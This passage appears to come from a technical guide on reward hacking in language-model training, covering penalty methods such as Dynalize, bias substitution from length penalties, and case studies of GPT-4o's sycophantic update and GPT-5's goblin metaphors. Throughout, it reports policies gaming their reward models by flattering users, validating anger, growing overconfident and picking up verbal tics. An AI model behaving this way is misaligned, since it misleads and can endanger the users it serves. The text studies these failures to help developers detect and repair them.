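Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average. Agreement can still rise sharply on some prompts. Suppose again that agreement earns 0.5 points more than correction on 35% of prompts and 0.5 less on the rest. At β = 0.1, a single penalty of about 0.37 keeps the overall agreement rate at 10%, but the rate on the first group of prompts still rises from 10% to about 29%.

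The penalty requires a detector that recognizes both a false belief in the prompt and agreement in the response. Users often only imply their beliefs, and mild endorsement is hard to distinguish from neutrality, so Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit the detector's errors. They did not train a policy with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n by subtracting an agreement signal. It remains untested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

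### Penalties that change during training

A fixed penalty covers only the exploits that the developer knew about before training. Baldo and colleagues developed a method called Dynalize, in which the list of penalties changes along with the policy. It has three parts:

- The *proposer* is the language model described earlier, which looks for flaws in the higher-scoring responses every five steps. Its instructions are to report only clear flaws and to return an empty list rather than penalize real quality.
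- The *buffer* is the list of active penalties. Each round adds at most one penalty, and a penalty leaves the buffer after a step in which no response triggers it.
- The *judge* is a smaller language model that checks every response against the whole buffer in one pass.

The reward for each response is then:

training reward = score − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that the judge finds)

The proposer runs in the background, so it doesn't pause training. The judge adds computation, however, since 200 steps of 512 responses require more than 100,000 checks.

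Training compares each response's reward with the average for 16 responses to the same prompt. A penalty has no effect if all 16 show the penalized behavior, because deducting the same amount from each leaves the comparison unchanged. If a behavior appears in 99% of responses, only about 15% of groups of 16 will contain a response without it, so it's important to catch the behavior early. But Dynalize can't act before a behavior appears. Replies that began with "Okay" spread just as they did without penalties until a penalty for them entered the buffer.

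A behavior can also return after its penalty has left the buffer. If the behavior appears in 0.1% of responses, there is a 60% chance that none of the 512 responses in a given step will contain it. In the short-story run, a penalty for excessive length entered the buffer at step 25, and a reworded version entered at step 45.

Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize with training on the reward model alone, using a 35-billion-parameter policy. The counseling scores are from MindEval, and the story scores are from EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a 0-to-100 benchmark that is also graded by a language model.

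| Task and checkpoint | Reward model alone | Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counseling, average over steps 150 to 200 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Counseling, final step | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Stories, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, average over steps 150 to 200 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Stories, final step | 54.8 | 60.5 |

Late in training, Dynalize led by 0.45 points in counseling and 4.8 in writing, partly because the other runs continued past their peaks. Stopping each run at its best checkpoint would give differences of 0.23 and 3.2 points.

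Quality also declined under Dynalize between the best checkpoint and the final one, by 0.12 points in counseling and 1.6 in writing. Without penalties, it declined by 0.32 and 4.1 points. Some decline is expected because the best of several noisy scores is usually inflated by chance, but these results don't show that the penalties stopped overoptimization completely.

About half of Dynalize's late lead in counseling came from the criterion for natural, unformulaic communication, where it scored 3.66 and the reward model alone scored 2.52. It led by 0.19 to 0.35 points on each of the other four criteria. This is the pattern to expect if the penalties mainly suppressed stock phrases and templates.

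### Reliance on language-model judges

GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, played the patients in the benchmark conversations and graded the results, so the policy may simply have learned to match GLM 5.2's standard for good counseling. To test this, Baldo and colleagues had two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, grade the same conversations. Dynalize's late lead was 0.46 points with one and 0.64 with the other, so the lead is unlikely to come from a quirk in GLM 5.2's grading.

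The new graders could still share a preference with GLM 5.2 that psychologists don't have. They may all prefer shorter replies, for example, because many of the penalties target wordiness and the policy trained without penalties wrote longer replies. The paper reports no ratings by psychologists and no regrading of the stories.

Dynalize also applies penalties without establishing whether the reward model or the raters are at fault. One of its penalties applies to stories where a skeptic comes around to the hero's view within a single scene, and another to stories where a twist reveals that a harmful act saved lives. The readers whose choices trained the reward model may have enjoyed such stories. The runs produced only 15 to 20 penalties each, so a person could easily check each one against the intended standard before it takes effect.

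Penalties can also overlap, so that one behavior is penalized several times. The five counseling penalties cover much the same habit of unrequested explanation, but a step meant to remove duplicates missed them. If four of them were active at once, a response could lose 2 points for a single explanation and 0.5 for opening with "Okay". The difference would reflect how the proposer divided up the behavior rather than how harmful each behavior is.

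### Side effects of a length penalty

Even an accurate judge can't prevent bias substitution. Lamparth and colleagues report an example from a plain length penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps against a Skywork reward model, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and four runs at each setting. They asked the trained models general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and had them state how likely each answer was to be correct. The models also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

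| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objected | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the largest length penalty, responses were shorter and multiple-choice accuracy stayed about the same, but the model got more open questions wrong while becoming more confident. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence near their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. The proposed explanation is that reward models favor confident wording and hedges take up tokens, so dropping "I'm not certain, but" can both raise the reward model's score and reduce the length penalty.

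The penalty clearly did harm, but the evidence that optimization shifted toward confidence is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, of which 0.15 came from falling accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the policy's reward came to depend more on confidence, or measure whether the models declined to answer more often. They used only one starting model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Results also varied widely between runs. At λ = 8, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 0.29 to 0.52.

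The penalty may have been too large. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens. A penalty of 4 brought them back to about their original length, and the interval for accuracy, 0.47 to 0.57, still included the starting value. The clear damage appeared at a penalty of 8, which made responses much shorter than before training. A penalty chosen only to prevent an increase in length, on the same principle as Shapira and colleagues' penalty on agreement, would have been no larger than about 4.

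A model may replace a suppressed feature with others that the reward model favors if they are correlated with it. For example, Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses by eight models to people who described a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. At roughly four characters per token, a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens would favor these endorsements by about 2.5 points. In the training runs, however, the models did not become significantly more likely to abandon correct answers. They already did so often before training, which may have left little room for an increase.

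### Why test scores can't rule out substitution

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of a repair by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the repaired reward. They compare the two on true quality and on spurious features other than the one the repair targets. Spurious features are features that don't affect true quality.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
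|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Contaminated success |
| Same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In this scheme, both increases and decreases in other spurious features count as changes. A length penalty that improved quality and also reduced flattery would therefore be a contaminated success, though most developers would welcome it. The direction of each change is therefore worth recording along with the class.

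Developers usually evaluate a repaired reward model on a fixed set of responses because this requires no policy training. The paper's main theorem shows that no score based only on such a set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set.

The proof constructs an example with three abstract features, which can stand for length, flattery and quality. The reward model adds the three together, but only quality matters. The features are uncorrelated in the test set, so subtracting length from the reward appears to remove the length bias and do nothing else.

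The result of training, however, depends on the reference policy. With β = 1 and features measured in standard deviations, removing the reward for length raises quality by 0.5 if the reference policy's longer responses tend to be worse (a correlation of −0.5), and lowers it by 0.5 if they tend to be better (+0.5). Similarly, whether flattery changes depends on its correlation with length. The test set is the same in every case because it contains none of the reference policy's responses.

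The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The test responses come from a different source than the reference policy. If they came from the reference policy, the developer could weight each one by e^(score/β) and estimate the outcome of training. The estimate would be unreliable if training favored responses that the reference policy rarely produces.
- Training reaches the ideal policy for the given β. Real runs only approximate it.
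- The claim concerns what can happen, not what usually happens. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Test scores are therefore informative, but they can't establish that a particular repair worked.

A companion theorem shows that measuring true quality and the other spurious features in both trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The hard part in practice is measuring true quality and deciding which features to watch.

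Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published remedies for length bias, using five reward models to choose the best of 64 responses to each prompt. Huang and colleagues' (2025) calibration method fits a curve to scores and lengths across all prompts and subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

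But best-of-n and policy training compare responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three reward models also switched from favoring longer responses to favoring shorter ones. The calibration made the chosen responses significantly worse for two of the five reward models and better for two others, though all four effects were small.

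The other remedy removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations. It brought the within-prompt correlations closer to zero for all five reward models and improved the chosen responses for four of them. Lamparth and Fein helped develop this remedy, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Their survey of 30 papers on bias mitigation found none with enough evidence to establish success as they define it. In five papers, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared in their own retests. Twelve others reported better policy quality but didn't track a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the effect on policy quality. Many of these remedies may work well, but the published evidence can't rule out substitution.

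### A check for any remedy

Relabeling, retraining and penalties all change the reward the policy optimizes, so the same check works for all three. The steps below adapt recommendations by Lamparth and colleagues to a catalogue of exploits.

1. Before training, choose the features to watch. These should include length, stated confidence, sycophancy and the other catalogue entries, along with any behavior that would avoid the penalty. For unsourced figures, that means spelled-out numbers and invented sources.
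2. Starting from the same reference policy, do one short run on the old reward and one on the repaired reward, both at the β planned for production. Best-of-n is a cheaper substitute. If several reference policies will use the reward, test at least two.
3. Compare the quality of the two policies using correct answers, experts or a judge that had no part in the repair.
4. Measure how often each watched feature appears in responses from both policies.
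5. Compare the spread of reward scores before and after the repair. If the repair halves every score gap, all the rankings stay the same, but training behaves as if β had doubled.
6. If a penalty lowers quality, try a quarter, half and three-quarters of it. If one of these improves quality over the old reward, the full penalty was too large. If none does, the penalized feature probably contributed something useful.

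The results in the length experiment varied so much between runs that one run per reward could easily mislead. Watching many features also makes a false alarm more likely. With twenty independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one is 64%. The developer should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, and repeat the runs before acting on a surprising change. Even then, passing the check rules out substantial substitution only among the watched features.

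### Whether updating penalties prevent substitution

Dynalize partly answers the objection that a penalty just makes the policy replace one exploit with another. The proposer reads responses from the policy during training, so it may detect new habits that the policy develops. In the run with the retrained reward model, for example, it added the penalty for curt replies such as "Night."

In the original counseling run, the proposer was still adding penalties at step 187 of 200. The policy may have kept developing new habits, or the proposer may still have been working through old ones, since it could add only one penalty per round. The results fit the second explanation better. The policy trained without penalties showed more than four of the listed habits per reply, while the Dynalize policy showed fewer than two, so the penalties did not create these habits.

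If a spurious feature were more common with penalties than without them, that would be evidence of substitution. Baldo and colleagues mostly compared the policies on habits that Dynalize had penalized, where a reduction is expected. The better benchmark scores suggest either success or contaminated success, but aren't enough to distinguish between them. The paper reports no separate measurements of factual accuracy, stated confidence or sycophancy.

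A developer should also check whether the Dynalize policy still offers practical help when a patient needs it, because at least seven of the twenty penalties discourage explaining techniques, planning ahead or giving detailed instructions. One sample conversation may show this effect. After a patient admits that irritation "kinda took over", the reply from the policy trained without penalties lists three things to try that morning, while the Dynalize policy's reply is only a question about what happened. The question may well be the better reply, and one example is weak evidence about the policy as a whole.

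The paper also doesn't compare Dynalize with a fixed list of the same twenty penalties applied from the start. That comparison would show how much the updating helps, which matters to a developer who already has a catalogue from a probing run. They could put the catalogue in the buffer at the start and let the proposer add to it. Leaving a few minor exploits out of the buffer, and penalizing them only if they spread, would directly test for substitution.

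## Accepting an exploit

An exploit that the developer neither repairs nor penalizes may end up in the policy that people use. Leaving it alone can still be the right choice for any of three reasons, each of which needs different evidence: the preference behind it is sound, the production run won't reach it, or a repair would take more work or carry more risk than the exploit's harm justifies.

### The preference is sound

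Some catalogue entries aren't exploits, and the precise ranges of uncertainty on He and colleagues' list may be an example. The developer can accept such an entry if judges applying the intended standard prefer the responses with the feature in matched pairs, and by a margin close to the reward model's, since a reward model can overvalue a good feature. The judges need facts that the original raters may have lacked, such as whether a range came from real data. They should also compare whole sets of replies, as for the "Okay" opening.

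A developer who wants to avoid a repair may be tempted to reinterpret the standard to fit the policy. Writing the standard down before the probing run makes this harder. If the standard later turns out to be wrong, the person responsible for it can change it openly and have the entry judged again.

### The production run won't reach it

The reachability estimate described earlier is a forecast that the developer can test on the finished policy before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI does this for misbehavior in general. Researchers have the new model write the next response in users' past conversations, then count how often each behavior appears. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tested the method on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4,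 the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at any usage data. Among behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 92% of the time.

Getting the direction right is easier than getting the rate right, and the 92% figure excludes smaller changes. The method also relies on conversations with an older model, so it could miss an exploit that appears mainly in a new feature. But a developer with a catalogue already knows what to look for. If the exploit turns up, the developer has to repair it or show that it does little harm.

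### A repair would do more harm than good

In the invented ranking of five exploits, a penalty that removed 90% of the harm from the "Okay" opening would reduce expected harm by 0.51. The same penalty might also double the harm from flattery, adding 2.4. If the chance of that side effect exceeds about 21%, the penalty would add more expected harm than it removes, and the developer should accept the "Okay" opening even if the repair takes no effort.

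In Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment, for example, accepting 12 extra tokens per response would have been much better than applying the largest penalty, which reduced accuracy.

To accept an exploit for this reason, the developer needs an estimate of its harm and the results of a trial repair. A lack of complaints isn't enough evidence of low harm, especially when users enjoy the exploit.

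### Stopping early instead of repairing

A developer can make acceptance safer by stopping the run sooner or raising β, but both also reduce the improvement from training. Suppose unsourced figures appear in 2% of the reference policy's responses, a useful summary appears in 30%, and each adds 1.1 to the score. Under the odds rule, the ideal policy would have the following rates:

| Feature | Before training | β = 0.7 | β = 1.4 |
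|---|---|---|---|
| Unsourced figures | 2% | 9% | 4% |
| Useful summary | 30% | 67% | 48% |

Doubling β halves the rate of unsourced figures, but it also removes half of the increase in useful summaries, because the KL penalty applies to both behaviors whether or not they deserved their reward scores.

In the counseling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the run without penalties finished 0.55 points below the best benchmark score with penalties. Stopping that run at its peak would have recovered 0.32 of those points. For short stories, it would have recovered 4.1 of 7.3 points. By this rough estimate, stopping early would have achieved a little over half of the penalties' gain in both tasks, with less computation and no new risk of bias substitution.

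Early stopping doesn't remove habits the policy had from the start. Baldo and colleagues found that the average number of listed habits per reply almost tripled during training, to more than four, so it must have started above one. At its peak, the policy scored 3.29 for natural, unformulaic communication, compared with 3.66 late in the run with penalties.

The developer also has to know when to stop training. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping a run automatically when its scores on outside evaluations fall. In simulations that included both healthy and reward-exploiting runs, 98% of the runs it flagged were exploiting their reward, and it flagged only 1.5% of the healthy ones. No one has yet validated it on real training records. It also works only if the evaluations can detect the exploit. Scores on a mathematics test, for example, won't fall because a policy has become more flattering.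 The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a wider set of checks, including fresh human judgments and adversarial prompts.

### GPT-4o and the approval of users

Two habits that reached ChatGPT users show how accepting an exploit can go wrong. Neither case began with a probing run, so OpenAI had not catalogued either habit before release.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

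OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four employees as saying that these users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return daily.

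Some expert testers disagreed, saying the model "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and that three employees described a Slack channel created to discuss the model's sycophancy.

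OpenAI released the update anyway because the test users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the company could see that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

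The A/B test was poor evidence for accepting the behavior, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If training teaches a model to earn users' immediate approval, users will probably approve of it in a test too, so their approval is weak evidence that it meets the intended standard. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written policy for model behavior, discouraged sycophancy, and the expert testers were the ones judging the model against it.

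OpenAI made another decision to accept an exploit when it chose which version to roll back to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it returned to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also came to describe as too sycophantic, because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI had poor information about the harm it was accepting, since it wasn't searching conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. They don't attribute all of these cases to one version, and the cases don't show how many crises a different version would have prevented.

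### Was GPT-4o's reward faithful to its users?

The evidence suggests that the reward model accurately captured a flawed preference. Users preferred the sycophantic version in tests, although sycophancy went against the Model Spec. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams similarly concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

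But the A/B test compared whole models, and users may have preferred the new one for its other changes, despite the flattery. No published test shows users choosing between a flattering reply and a plain one with the same content. OpenAI also has not published how strongly the thumbs-based reward favored flattery, so both h and m are unknown. Shapira and colleagues say the evidence that preference signals cause sycophancy, including OpenAI's account, is mostly observational and cannot separate the possible causes.

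The way OpenAI combined its rewards may also be at fault. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the primary reward deducts 1 point for flattery and the users' reward adds 0.8. Flattery then lowers the combined reward by 0.64 points if the weights are 80% and 20%, but raises it by 0.08 if they are 40% and 60%. Even if both rewards perfectly modeled the people they learned from, this change in weights would make the policy more flattering.

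Users' approval probably contributed to the sycophancy, but by an unknown amount. OpenAI could have measured the effect with the randomized comparison of approval rates described earlier.

### Goblins in the GPT-5 series

The other habit looked much less serious. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing tendency to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

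That judgment was reasonable for a single model, since one goblin in an answer does no harm. But OpenAI's post gives a percentage increase without the underlying rate, so readers can't tell how common goblins were. An increase of 175% could be a rise from 0.004% of responses to 0.011%, or from 4% to 11%.

OpenAI investigated again after a larger increase with GPT-5.4. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favor the responses with the creature words.

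This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. It also described a feedback loop in which the model's own responses become training examples for later fine-tuning, which makes the habit more common. This is a reason to be careful even with harmless exploits. If a word appears in 0.1% of responses and each new model multiplies that rate by 2.75, it will appear in about 2% of responses after three models.

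OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored the creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI instructed the model in Codex, its coding product, never to talk about goblins, pigeons and several other creatures unless they are clearly relevant (quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, 2026). The instruction suppresses the habit in one product without changing the model, and OpenAI published a command for removing the instruction.

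The post doesn't explain why the reward favored these words, or whether the reward came from human choices or from a language model following a description of the personality. If people made the choices, they may have liked the creatures, or the creatures may have accompanied jokes they liked. If a language model gave the scores, it may have correctly scored a goblin metaphor as playful, which the Nerdy instructions required. The problem would then be repetition, as with the "Okay" opening. The comparison of training responses doesn't settle this, because responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways.

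### What to record

In November 2025, OpenAI had a measurement and judged that it wasn't alarming, but in its post it didn't give a level at which it would look again. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to approve model behavior explicitly for each launch, to let qualitative concerns block a release, and to explain known limitations when announcing updates. An acceptance record could support all three promises. It should contain at least the reason for acceptance, the measured prevalence, and the changes that would reopen the decision. The entries below are invented.

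| Exploit | Reason for acceptance | Measured prevalence | Reopen the decision if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | Judges applying the standard favor them about as strongly as the reward model does | 50% of responses | The style guide changes, or a new reward model favors lists more strongly |
| Nonsense text | The production run shouldn't reach it | None in 3,000 responses, so probably below 0.1% | β falls, the run gets longer, or the reference policy changes |
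| Creature metaphors | They do less harm than the available repair | 0.1% overall, 3% in the playful personality | The rate doubles in any setting, or the responses become training data |

A reviewer should record prevalence separately for each important setting. In the last row, the overall rate looks negligible, but users of the playful personality see the habit thirty times as often. The reviewer should also record testers' objections and the reasons for overruling them, so that the team can revisit the original warning if users later complain.

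A rule for reopening the decision works only if the developer collects enough responses to notice the change. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.275%, the developer needs about 9,600 responses from each model. This is the same proportional increase as in goblin mentions after GPT-5.1. Counting a word in that many responses is easy, but detecting flattery requires a judge to read every response, so the developer may have to settle for a rule that catches only larger changes.
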